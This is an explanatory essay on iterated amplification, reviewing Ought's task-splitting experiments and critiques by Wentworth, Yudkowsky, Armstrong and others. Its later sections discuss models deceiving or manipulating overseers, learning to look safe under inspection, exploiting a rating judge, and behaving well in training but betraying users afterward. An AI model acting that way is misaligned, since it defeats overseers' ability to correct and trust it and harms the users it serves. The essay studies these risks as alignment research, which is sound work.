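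The puzzles were simpler than real tasks in other ways too. A computer could calculate the correct answers, so progress was easy to measure, and the researchers could choose suitable training questions in advance. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need far more examples for realistic tasks, where imitating a person might require a high-quality language model. They still thought learning to decompose a task would take less training than learning the task itself, because splitting a task with X's help is easier than doing the task without that help. But this assumes the task can be split into parts that X can help with, which the researchers guaranteed by their choice of puzzles.

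Evans and colleagues wrote in July 2019 that this was still the only paper to have implemented the method, and that nobody had published research aimed at tasks in ordinary language.

### From puzzles to transit systems

Christiano and colleagues offered a worked outline rather than an experiment as evidence that people can split up real tasks. In it, someone choosing between two designs for a city's transit system splits the question into comparing their usefulness, comparing their total costs, and looking for risks in each.

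Each of these splits further. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of passengers each design serves well or badly, how many people are likely to use it, and how fast and reliable it would be. To forecast use, someone could measure current ridership, correct for measurement errors, and extrapolate. To estimate construction costs, they could find comparable projects, estimate their costs, and work out how the new project differs.

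The cost question also includes how to weigh spending now against spending later. The outline splits this into the interest on money the city borrows, the return the money could earn elsewhere, and how much people prefer benefits sooner simply because they come sooner. That preference is one of the value judgments X has to learn from H.

The outline is sensible, and it shows that a person can begin to split a question they couldn't answer reliably. But it stops long before the questions become easy. Correcting ridership figures for measurement errors is a job for a specialist, and identifying the project's social consequences could occupy a research team for months. Unlike the rule for shuffles, the outline also doesn't guarantee that correct replies combine into a correct answer, because H might have left out the question that mattered.

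Christiano and colleagues would not have considered gaps like these fatal, because splitting only has to help somewhat. They argued that a copy of X that sees the subanswers will do better than one that doesn't. This is likely if the subanswers are reasonably good, but a confident and badly wrong ridership forecast could make the final decision worse. Finding out how often splitting helps in practice requires experiments with people.

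### Learning from the amplified answers

In the experiments, X learned by imitating the combined system's answers. Hubinger explains that with perfect imitation, which would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time, X would converge on HCH. The argument that X is safe would then depend on the argument that a tree of people is safe. In practice, imitation also depends on the answers giving X enough information to learn efficiently.

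Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use ratings instead. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes how this could work. X proposes an answer, and the combined system rates it. Training then adjusts X to make that answer more likely, by an amount proportional to the rating. Christiano commented that this was the version he usually had in mind. The combined system rates each answer immediately, so training doesn't reward X for anything the answer causes later.

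If people are better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, Hubinger thought, ratings would probably teach X more efficiently than imitation, and X might find ideas that no person would have had. But perfect training would then lead to a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than to HCH. Each model is trained to win the approval of a person one level further down, who is consulting an earlier model trained in the same way. An argument that a tree of people is safe doesn't cover those models.

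Wei Dai pointed out another problem in the comments on William_S's post. If the combined system has any weakness as a judge, training for long enough will produce an answer that exploits it. That answer will get a high rating, so training will make it more common. William_S agreed and said the judge would have to be robust. He hoped it could put more computation into each answer as the number of answers grew, or reject many plausible answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but said both ideas still needed work.

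Hubinger mentions that training on ratings can still converge on HCH if the person rates X's answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it. This presumably gives up the main advantage of ratings, because an idea the person would never have had would score badly.

Imitation and ratings both judge X only by its answers. Hubinger's proposals also check how X produces them. The combined system acts as overseer. It uses interpretability tools to look for deception or other dangerous behaviour inside X, and it tries to provoke such behaviour. In one proposal, the overseer does this each time X gets a new version of the combined system to imitate. This assumes the checks are frequent enough to catch deception before X learns to hide it. The overseer is always at least as capable as the systems X has learned to imitate. However, X could become more capable than those systems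 by compressing what they do, and the method needs this compression to be competitive.

His other proposal makes the inspection part of training. X is trained both to imitate the combined system and to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance that X will cause a catastrophe. This could steer X away from deception before it starts, but X might instead learn to look safe to the overseer. Both proposals depend on how well the overseer's tools reveal what is going on inside X. Hubinger suggested that the overseer could look for a simpler property that rules out deception, such as whether X chooses answers by a fixed standard, like closeness to HCH, rather than by their consequences.

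## Experiments on splitting problems into small parts

Whether X learns by imitation or from ratings, iterated amplification works only if people can split hard problems into useful parts. The 2018 puzzles couldn't test this, because a program did the splitting.

Ought tried to test with people whether a group can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces for individuals who "don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018). In the strict version of this hypothesis, each piece has to be self-contained, so a piece of a hard physics problem must make sense to someone who has never seen the problem and may not know that it involves physics. In ordinary teamwork, people usually know what the team is trying to do.

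The pieces have to be small so that developers can collect enough training data. A developer can pay thousands of people for ten minutes of work each, but can't collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten years.

This is a question about ability, separate from whether the system is safe. A tree of well-meaning people might never do harm and still be very bad at planning a transit system. The method would then be safe but not competitive.

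### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of it, until somebody got the answer. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that checks answers automatically. A simple one is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

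One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for problems like those in the relay, and the organisers expected the relay to take substantially longer. They recruited 103 volunteer programmers, who started 40 problems and worked on them for 48 hours in total. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and the players solved four problems.

Most problems got very little work, which makes the result of four out of 40 weaker evidence against splitting problems up. In an interim count, Ought (2018) recorded 281 turns, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem. The average problem therefore received about as much time as one player might have needed alone, and the relay players had to spend part of each turn catching up. Some of them couldn't have solved the problems alone either, which made it harder to tell whether splitting caused a failure.

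The organisers described four of the chains in some detail:

| Problem | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved, with players building quickly on earlier work |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Unsolved, though the answer was off by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, probably because of one faulty line |

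The 41 players on the last problem spent almost seven hours on it in total. Their program kept a list of true-or-false markers for the digits of a number, and one line wrongly set the first digit's marker to false. The mistake was still there at the end of the chain. To find it, a player would probably have had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and by then the program was too complicated to understand in ten minutes.

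One player later recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime. Anyone who can program can do that without knowing what the test is for. The hypothesis requires pieces like this, but the players didn't always manage to leave one.

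The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these problems than one person working alone. They had made no rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve as they learned how to divide the work. They also pointed out that the relay wasn't a tree. Each player inherited everything that came before, whereas a copy in HCH sees only its own question. If splitting works best in a tree, the relay is weaker evidence of how well it works.

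### Reading questions in a tree

Ought also tested trees of subproblems, using a web app called Mosaic. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Nearly all the questions tested reading comprehension and came from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Each participant saw one piece of the problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or send parts of it to others.

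The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. According to Ought, questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split up. The time limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, and letting them take as long as they liked.

Slowness alone wouldn't rule out iterated amplification, since X's replies replace most of the tree. Losing information when a question is split would be a more serious problem, because X would learn from the worse answers. The sessions were too short to show how often that happened. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It called the experiments exploratory and judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard",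 but suspected it hadn't yet reached the hardest part.

### Checking instead of doing

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to split up tasks to asking them to split up the work of checking someone else's answer. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant might decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

Ought gave several reasons for the change in *What we do and why* (2019). If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, and somebody can tell which answers are good, there is no point in reproducing their work piece by piece. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. Ought had learned from experience that splitting any interesting task takes an enormous tree of subtasks. Finally, a worked example shows a model what to do but not how bad a different answer would be, whereas a judgment of the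 model's own answer can be used as a reward. Judgments therefore suit the version of iterated amplification that trains X on ratings.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read only 650 characters, much less than the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each proposed an answer, one honest and one meant to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. Each pair of answers created a new contest, which another judge settled under the same rules. Eventually a judge had to choose without asking anything. The experts could make any claim about the review, but they couldn't misquote it.

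By October, more than 60 participants were together spending over 150 hours a week on the experiments, which makes it harder to attribute the results to a lack of effort. Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown the method to be reliable. It had hoped that good ways of questioning the experts would emerge as people played, but many of the players' strategies only suited Pitchfork reviews and the rules of the game. Ought's staff had difficulty coming up with better ones.

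The trees also grew as large as before. One ran for more than two months and used 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, without producing an answer. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts chose one branch to explore and conceded the rest. It also decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them on single-layer trees.

### One step of an argument

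In the last of these studies, Ought (2020) dropped the questioning and gave each judge only one step of a finished argument to check.

An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the employee then wrote an argument for the claim, made up of subclaims supported by short quotations from the review. Another person chose quotations that counted against each step.

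The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought collected 2,722 of these estimates for 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It compared the full arguments with two shorter versions, one with just the claim and one with the claim and some quotations. The table shows results at the settings Ought considered best. The results for the shorter versions cover two more claims than those for the full arguments.

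| What the judges saw, in pieces | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the judges learned something from the arguments. When the full method accepted a claim, it was usually right. But it rejected more than half of the true claims, and the extra layer of subclaims led it to accept only one more true claim and one fewer false one. Ought said that its results didn't show whether the two deeper versions differed. Some judges of the full arguments had also seen slightly more text, which should have helped them.

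The accuracy figures depend heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. At least four judges rated each step, and they often disagreed widely. Ought had to choose which judge to follow, such as the most doubtful or the median, and how confident that judge had to be for the step to pass. For the 69% figure, a step passed roughly when even its most doubtful judge gave it more than a 23% chance. The average argument had about 32 estimates, so there were many chances for a single low estimate to get a true claim rejected.

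Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, which tends to make accuracy look better than it is. When it used the judges' 25th-percentile estimate and required 50% confidence, accuracy fell to 59%. With the median estimate and a 75% requirement, it was 55%. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average confidence in the claim was above 50% even when it was false.

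The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favour described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". Readers of the whole review could tell that the characters were immature adults, and that one was a college graduate. Suppose S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review. Ought found that many of the false claims had this form:

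P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim seems likely from the quotation alone but very unlikely given the rest of the review. However, the person arguing against it could quote only 200 characters, and the evidence was sometimes spread over a 5,000-character review.

Other errors came from gaps in the reasoning. One argument had several subclaims about a film's politics and its ban in China, plus one about the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading anyway. Together they seemed to show that the reviewer was glad the film's political message had reached the world, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the rebuttal, which could only consist of quotations, couldn't point it out.

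True claims failed for similar reasons. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, so no short quotation would show that the film is avant-garde. But in 8 of the 12 cases where a true claim failed, mistakes by the people who wrote the arguments contributed substantially.

Ought proposed letting people write rebuttals in their own words, checking the claims more carefully and building larger trees, but it hadn't yet tried any of these. The first two would fix faults in this design. Larger trees might capture meaning that is spread across a text, but that is the hypothesis itself, and the study didn't provide evidence for it. The claims were also unusually favourable, because Ought's staff wrote them and were told to pick ones that suited arguments of this size.

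### Problems that may not split

Some critics thought the outcome was predictable. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized the whole strategy in a deliberately one-sided post that he described as a rant. He called HCH an "Infinite Bureaucracy" and said that anyone who had worked for a company of more than a dozen people would know that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work.

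Wentworth accepted that some problems split well. Production lines divide manufacturing into simple jobs, and a competitive market lets firms buy parts without knowing how to make them. But someone had to find those divisions first, and he thought good ones were rare and hard to find. In his example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. They have every reason to cooperate, and owners and lawyers have worked together for centuries. Wentworth would still expect an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract than the two would together.

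He added that a general method for aligning AI would have to split nearly everything. If a problem has many essential parts, a single part that nobody can split may make the whole attempt fail. For example, if each part independently has a 95% chance of splitting well, all the parts of a 20-part problem would split well about 36% of the time, and all the parts of a 100-part problem about 0.6% of the time.

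This argument is weaker against iterated amplification than it looks, because splitting only has to help somewhat. If nobody can split a subquestion, X can still learn to answer it as well as an unaided person would, though that level limits everything that depends on the answer. The limit matters more when the hard part is the main idea rather than a detail, and judging by Wentworth's examples, it often is the main idea.

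Another commenter, who had spent years on engineering teams, agreed that ten people can design a better device than any one of them. In his experience, they do this by constantly explaining things to each other until each understands much of the others' work. The easiest fix for a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, and only someone who understands both would notice. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

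Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made a related objection to Christiano in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). Yudkowsky imagined workers who live for one day, starting with only arithmetic but clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. A worker might grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he chose this method because he thought no everyday comparison would explain it well enough for someone who didn't know calculus to use it.

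Hubinger's proofs show how much a tree of workers can compute by following instructions, but someone has to supply those instructions. Yudkowsky compared workers who don't understand the computation they are carrying out to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. He wasn't sure that workers with an IQ of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano replied that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, and that the obvious way to settle the disagreement was to "actually run the experiment". He hoped to find simpler tasks on which they expected different results, since Yudkowsky's example, inventing algorithms, was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

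Ought's experiments didn't test whether people can contribute to an idea they couldn't have understood themselves. The relay players already knew how to program, and the judges of film reviews only needed to read English. A closer test would give people hard exercises from a textbook they hadn't read, with too little time for any of them to learn the subject. People discussing the project raised this possibility, and one defender of the approach didn't expect a small group to succeed without additional tricks.

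### Copies of one worker

Defenders mainly replied to Wentworth that a tree of copies isn't an ordinary organisation. Wei Dai, who had himself criticised Christiano's scheme, pointed out that economists explain most of the inefficiency of firms by assuming that people have different interests, so the usual reasons for it disappear if everyone wants the same thing. Christiano and colleagues had made a similar point about office politics.

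Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house that spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what people could do. The house then began charging housemates $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home, which saved much argument. The housemates were honest and wanted each other to stay healthy, but they still needed the price because nobody knew how much a visit or a meal out was worth to someone else. Copies of one person would understand each other better than housemates do, but a copy that has seen only the cost question still doesn't know what the copy working on ridership found out.

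Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought the advantages of copies were larger than this. A company has to teach a complicated procedure to each new employee, but a model learns it once and then every copy can use it. If each copy splits its question in two, 100 rounds of training approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ copies, which might be able to use methods that no human group could.

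Wentworth accepted the argument about procedures, but thought that if so much depended on it, testing such procedures on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with doing some of this. He was less impressed by the argument from size, since bureaucracies generally seem to get worse as they grow. Another reader disagreed, noting that almost every company backed by Y Combinator that had sold or gone public for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. That shows that large groups can be valuable, but it is poor evidence about groups whose members each see one small piece, because employees can talk to each other and learn on the job.

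Wentworth also worried that the most persuasive messages would spread through a tree whether or not they were true, which would affect the tree's safety as well as its ability.

### How much the trials can settle

The results are hard to interpret partly because both sides claimed to have expected them. Before anyone had played the relay, Shah predicted that players would need more than 1,500 ten-minute turns to solve one hard Project Euler problem, over 50 times as long as a single person would take. He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, but thought that even there the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer alone.

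A participant told Wentworth that this did happen, and that it was usually the same person who did it. If so, some of the four solved problems weren't successes for splitting. The account is second-hand, though, and the players who solved Prize Strings do seem to have built on each other's work. In any case, a supporter of factored cognition had predicted the relay's result in advance, so it can't count for much against his view.

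Much the same is true of the other experiments. The defender who discussed the textbook exercises thought Ought had looked for tasks where success would support an argument for safety, rather than tasks where failure would rule the approach out. Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, acknowledged that the early trials were small and that the participants already knew the research behind them, and he thought larger trials would be necessary. In 2022, Ought said that when an experiment failed, it had been hard to tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. It called its findings "brittle" and thought they were unlikely to hold in real use.

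The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about what a vast tree of trained models could do, including one that uses language models to split the problems. They provide more evidence about how well people can split problems. Small groups with little training found it slow and difficult to divide even short reading questions, and the two years of work produced no method that participants could use reliably. That is modest evidence for Wentworth's claim that good divisions are hard to find, but it isn't evidence that none exist, because each experiment tried only a few ways of dividing the work.

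Iterated amplification needs results to improve as trees get deeper, and the evidence for this is the weakest. Ought directly compared depths only once, using arguments with and without one extra layer, and found no clear difference. It hoped to show that five-level trees could reliably judge more claims than two-level trees, and eventually judge claims about whole collections of books. But its next projects were forecasting and a research assistant called Elicit.

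## Whether the human's intentions survive the recursion

Ought's trials tested ability. Even if larger trees had worked, and copies of Hugh could plan a city's transit system ten minutes at a time, the city would still need a reason to trust the plan. Christiano's reason rested on the claims that a tree of well-meaning people acts well and that a model trained to copy the tree acts like it.

### Christiano's argument for the tree

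In the 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky that MIRI published, Christiano said that misalignment comes from optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores well on some measure, like the one that found the lagoon in CoastRunners. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful searching, combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful search, and repeat. He didn't claim that anything made of good parts is good. In the tree that answers the tram question, every copy is trying to help, and none gains by working against the person who asked.

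Christiano also expected mistakes to shrink, because the copies would be corrigible. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he used the word for an agent that helps people work out whether they built the right AI, correct it if they didn't, and stay informed and in control. An AI that simply pursues a slightly wrong idea of what the city wants has a reason to resist correction, since a corrected AI would pursue that idea less well. A corrigible AI with the same wrong idea would expect its supervisor to want the idea fixed, so it would help fix it. It would also want any AI it helped to build to follow the supervisor's preferences, not its own mistaken version of them. Christiano therefore thought of alignment as a broad basin, in which an agent that starts close enough to being aligned moves closer over time.

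He thought training could get an agent into the basin because the necessary judgments are easy. Predicting that people would object to being misled takes much less skill than planning a subtle deception, so an AI capable of the deception should be able to predict the objection. Corrigibility would also protect the system as it grew. Its values might drift over many rounds, but it would keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift became large enough to destroy its corrigibility.

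Christiano conceded that none of this was formal, and that learned corrigibility gives no protection when the learning is unreliable. Some later researchers accepted that the basin exists but doubted that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate wishes would put the AI in it.

### Good people who can't see the whole

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the workers' good intentions only apply to things they understand. He borrowed John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who speaks only English follows written instructions that let the room he sits in hold a conversation in Chinese. The room may understand Chinese, but the man can't make it order the food he likes. Similarly, if good people operate the parts of a computer by hand and none of them knows what it is computing, their goodness has no effect on the result. Letting them refuse a step doesn't help, because they can't tell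 which steps are harmful. For example, a copy of Hugh who compares two labelled numbers doesn't know whether they count passengers or people who will lose their homes.

Yudkowsky also warned that the tree might, without anyone intending it, search for whatever makes the workers report high approval. If the search became cleverer than the workers, he expected it to find ways of manipulating them.

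Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search, and said that amplification works only if ability can grow without such a search. He thought the real disagreement was whether people can split up thinking. The tree's safety therefore depends on the same unproven assumption as its ability. If people can't divide a problem into steps they understand, a big enough tree might still solve it through dangerous blind search.

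Christiano gave an example in *Universality and security amplification*. One copy asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and asks another copy which behaviour would be best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they create a planner that pursues a possibly mistaken description and has no reason to defer to the user. Christiano concluded that Hugh can't rely on being sensible. Hugh would have to know which kinds of search cause trouble, and nobody had a theory for identifying them. Christiano expected to make progress on one, and said this was realistically his only reason for thinking that things would go well.

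### Armstrong's objections

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong thought the goal of preserving alignment was itself confused. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he pointed out that most systems are aligned only for particular jobs and with particular powers. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can't send messages. Call the model after n rounds Aₙ, the tasks people give it Tₙ, and the actions open to it Pₙ. Armstrong accepted that some procedure could probably guarantee this:

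If Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ.

But people will give the new model harder tasks and more power, so they need to know whether Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ₊₁ using Pₙ₊₁. The old model's safety on its old tasks isn't enough to show that.

Armstrong also doubted that a copy given only a small piece of a problem could know what counts as behaving well. For example, a driver taking someone to a meeting might reasonably run over a common city pigeon but not the last male passenger pigeon. Either every copy needs the full context, which defeats the purpose of splitting the problem, or its instructions have to cover every possible trade-off, which is about as hard as aligning an AI.

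Hugh is vulnerable too, because in later rounds he depends on the models to summarise information and predict consequences. The wording of a summary can push him towards almost any decision, even if every sentence is true. A shared bias would be enough to cause this without the models conspiring, and since they are all copies of one model, they would share all its biases.

The bias could come from something as ordinary as Hugh's impatience. Suppose he asks several copies for a plan and stops them all when he sees one he likes. Training on the result favours models that quickly produce plans Hugh likes, whether or not the plans are good. Armstrong thought a few rounds of this would make the models extremely good at manipulating Hugh, but that seems too fast. Even if each model kept the full effect of earlier selection, choosing the best of eight plans in each of four rounds would amount to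 choosing the best of 4,096. This would favour flattering plans but probably wouldn't produce a highly skilled manipulator. Still, the pressure would continue for as long as the training did, and checking for manipulation would also favour models that look innocent.

Wei Dai replied that the guest post Armstrong had mainly relied on didn't mention corrigibility, which was central to the scheme. Each model is supposed to try to help the user and keep the user in control, and this should be easier to learn than the user's values and more tolerant of errors. Dai warned that this advantage might be illusory, and he granted that the scheme wouldn't work if the person at the start were, for example, a religious fanatic. Armstrong answered that he had repeatedly failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work.

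### An honest person with good reasons to lie

Even a tree that copies Hugh perfectly has a problem, because Hugh has aims of his own. One critic imagined asking Hugh for the capital of France when he knows that writing "42" will save the world and writing anything else will doom it. Hugh would write "42", and so would HCH. This extends Collman's point about trivial questions to deception. A tree that copies Hugh will ignore or mislead the user whenever Hugh, given the tree's enormous resources, would think this justified. He might never lie in ordinary life, but he has never faced a situation where a lie could prevent a catastrophe and there was no time to persuade anyone.

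The student whose review of the scheme had prompted this criticism replied that the first system only has to be a meek research assistant that does whatever people ask. But the system was supposed to be safe because it imitates a person. Asking for meekness means asking it not to imitate the person in some situations, so something else has to make it safe there. Limiting what Hugh can write wouldn't change what he wants, and if he couldn't write "42" he would look for another way to get the message out. Choosing a Hugh who takes instructions very seriously would help with everyday questions, but it would help least in the situations that matter most, when the stakes are high enough for a conscientious person to disobey.

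### Messages that are good at spreading

In the discussion of his 2022 post, Wentworth explained that persuasive messages could be a problem even if no copy has bad intentions. A copy near the bottom of the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, then give an argument. The copy that receives this reply has to decide whether to pass it on. The messages that reach the top are therefore the ones copies tend to pass on, whether or not they are true.

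The effect is strong in a large tree. The tree for the tram question had a million copies at the bottom, and five other copies must pass on a message from one of them before it reaches Hugh. Suppose one in 10,000 of the bottom copies writes a message like this, which makes 100 messages. Each reader has a 90% chance of passing on the most persuasive message and a 10% chance of passing on any other. The most persuasive message then has about a 59% chance of reaching Hugh, while the chance that at least one of the other 99 does is about 0.1%. If Hugh sees a strange message, it is almost certainly the most persuasive one.

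Dai had already defended the tree by arguing that copies with one goal have no conflicts of interest. He added that it has unlimited free labour, and asked why these two advantages together weren't enough. Wentworth replied that sincere people also tend, without thinking, to leave out evidence against their own answers, avoid tests that might prove them wrong, and blame errors on someone else. An answer that omits contrary evidence looks more convincing, so it is more likely to be passed on, whatever the people intend. Dai's defence was only partial, since he was sceptical of HCH for this and other reasons.

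Another commenter thought the tree was vulnerable mainly because the copies never check their ideas against the world, and suggested letting them run experiments. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic about the tree. He also expected copies of himself to watch for this kind of selection, but he didn't trust that expectation much, since most people probably believe a bureaucracy made of themselves would do better than a real one.

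In a separate discussion, one reader argued that the dangerous messages, those most likely to take over, are self-repairing, meaning that a person who receives a slightly garbled version passes on a cleaner one. He expected them to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour. A moral panic would fit the description. Christiano had listed this kind of selection among messages as an open problem. He thought that two fixes he had already proposed would probably solve it, but that the tools to analyse it were missing.

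### Outvoting the bad copy

Christiano's reliability amplification is meant to handle copies that occasionally behave badly by chance. Without it, failures build up from level to level, as wrong answers can in the card puzzle. If Hugh's answer depends on ten replies, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad, and one bad reply ruins the answer, he fails 9.6% of the time.

His remedy was to have three agents discuss a decision, propose an action each, and vote on the proposals. In the simplest case, where there is one right answer and each agent errs independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

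3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. It reduces a small error rate ε to about 3ε², so it helps most when the agents are already reliable. Suppose each round of amplification makes errors about ten times as common and is followed by a vote. An error rate of 0.1% rises to 1%, then falls to about 0.03%. An error rate of 1% rises to 9.6% and falls only to 2.6%, so the error rate grows every round. The break-even point is about a third of a percent. Christiano made the argument in general form and concluded that, with a good enough start, the system would become more capable and more reliable together.

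The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows what happens if some of the 10% are questions that every copy gets wrong and the other errors are independent.

| Share of errors that all copies make together | One copy | Majority of three | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.8% | Almost 0% |
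| Half | 10% | 5.8% | 5% |
| Four-fifths | 10% | 8.1% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding voters can't remove the errors that the copies share. If a question misleads each copy 60% of the time, a majority vote of three raises the error rate to 65%.

Voting also requires the copies to agree on which answers are good. Without that agreement, if there are 99 good answers and one bad one, the error rate can't fall below 1%. The copies can discuss the answers to reach agreement, but one malicious agent that is much cleverer than the others could win the discussion. Discussion also takes time that the copies would otherwise spend on the problem, so each vote makes the system slightly less capable. Christiano thought the benefits of voting would probably outweigh these drawbacks.

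### Making bad messages harder to find

Security amplification is meant to deal with the shared errors by making a group harder to attack than any of its members, so that after enough rounds nobody could find a message that makes the group misbehave. Christiano's method was to keep any one copy from seeing the whole message, which led to the reading limits that reduced Hugh's work to clerical tasks.

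In one of Christiano's examples, a person misbehaves on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each copy of the person sees one word and reports its meaning, the group can understand the sentence although no copy reads the phrase. An attacker would then have to get the group to produce the phrase itself, which is harder if the copies choose their wording partly at random. A false argument that people find irresistible is more difficult to defend against, because some copy eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano hoped that copies could judge the steps in a more abstract form. He couldn't rule out an argument that stays convincing however abstractly people examine it, and he wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack.

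Nobody has shown that security amplification works. Christiano later added a note to his proposal that this way of splitting messages clearly couldn't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. A comment criticising security amplification won a $3,000 prize in *Prize for probable problems*. A later reader searched the forum where most of this discussion took place and found one passing mention of the idea or its method in three years.

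### A faithful copy in training

Someone who had worked with Ought pointed out that a tree of subquestions divides the work into tasks that people can read, so they could trace a bad answer to the subquestion where the error occurred. Distillation makes this much harder because it replaces the tree with a neural network. The second claim, that the trained model acts like the tree, therefore needs its own argument.

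A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, and Yudkowsky found this the most promising part of Christiano's work. A method that rewards only results can't guarantee this. A program that solves a Rubik's Cube might also use the computer's memory chips to send radio signals, and a test that checks only the cube would miss it. A perfect copy of a person who wouldn't write such a program wouldn't write it either. But whether an imperfect copy can be trusted depends on how it differs from the person. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy that differed from Christiano only in being slightly less intelligent. If we know only that people can't distinguish the copy from a person, it could have any flaw that people can't detect.

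He also thought imitation was harder than it sounds. Building a program that beats a great Go player is easier than building one whose games scholars would mistake for that player's. An AI that can imitate people closely would therefore be powerful, and possibly dangerous, before the scheme had made anything safe. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it.

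The danger in an imperfect copy is inner misalignment. X might plan towards some goal other than answering as the tree would, and give the expected answers because doing so serves that goal for now. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds that the training process may favour a model with the wrong goal even if the score rewards only good behaviour.

Ordinary testing isn't much help with rare failures. If X would betray the user on one question in ten million, and training uses a million random questions, there is about a 90% chance that training never includes one of those questions. Real use would involve far more questions, including different kinds. A model that could tell training from real use could behave well throughout training and betray the user only afterward.

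### Why the overseer has to look inside

Christiano once considered training a very large number of models, comparing their predictions, and discarding those that turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take about 14 million day-long samples of a person's work, and that using a million models would multiply the computation required by a million. Christiano thought that far fewer samples would do, but agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and considered even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless. He had also become pessimistic about representing many models efficiently inside one. By 2018 he was more optimistic about verification (proving that a model will never do certain things) and transparency (understanding a model's internals).

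He also proposed adversarial training, in which a person or another model looks for inputs that make X misbehave and then trains X on them. The searcher has to find every kind of failure, because a single missed one could cause a catastrophe. Some inputs may also be impossible to produce in advance. If X misbehaves only when a document carries a bank's genuine digital signature, testers who can't forge the signature will never see the failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the approach on a classifier that blocks text in which someone gets injured, using human testers who had a tool to help them find its failures. The experiment was a sensible start, but a filter's mistakes are different from the behaviour of a model that is avoiding detection.

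The overseer can also be exploited, as Dai had warned about training on ratings. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* extends this warning to overseers that are themselves trained models, and adds that the learner doesn't need to be cunning to exploit them, since the small adjustments of ordinary training may be enough. This applies directly to iterated amplification, where the overseer is a person who relies on trained models.

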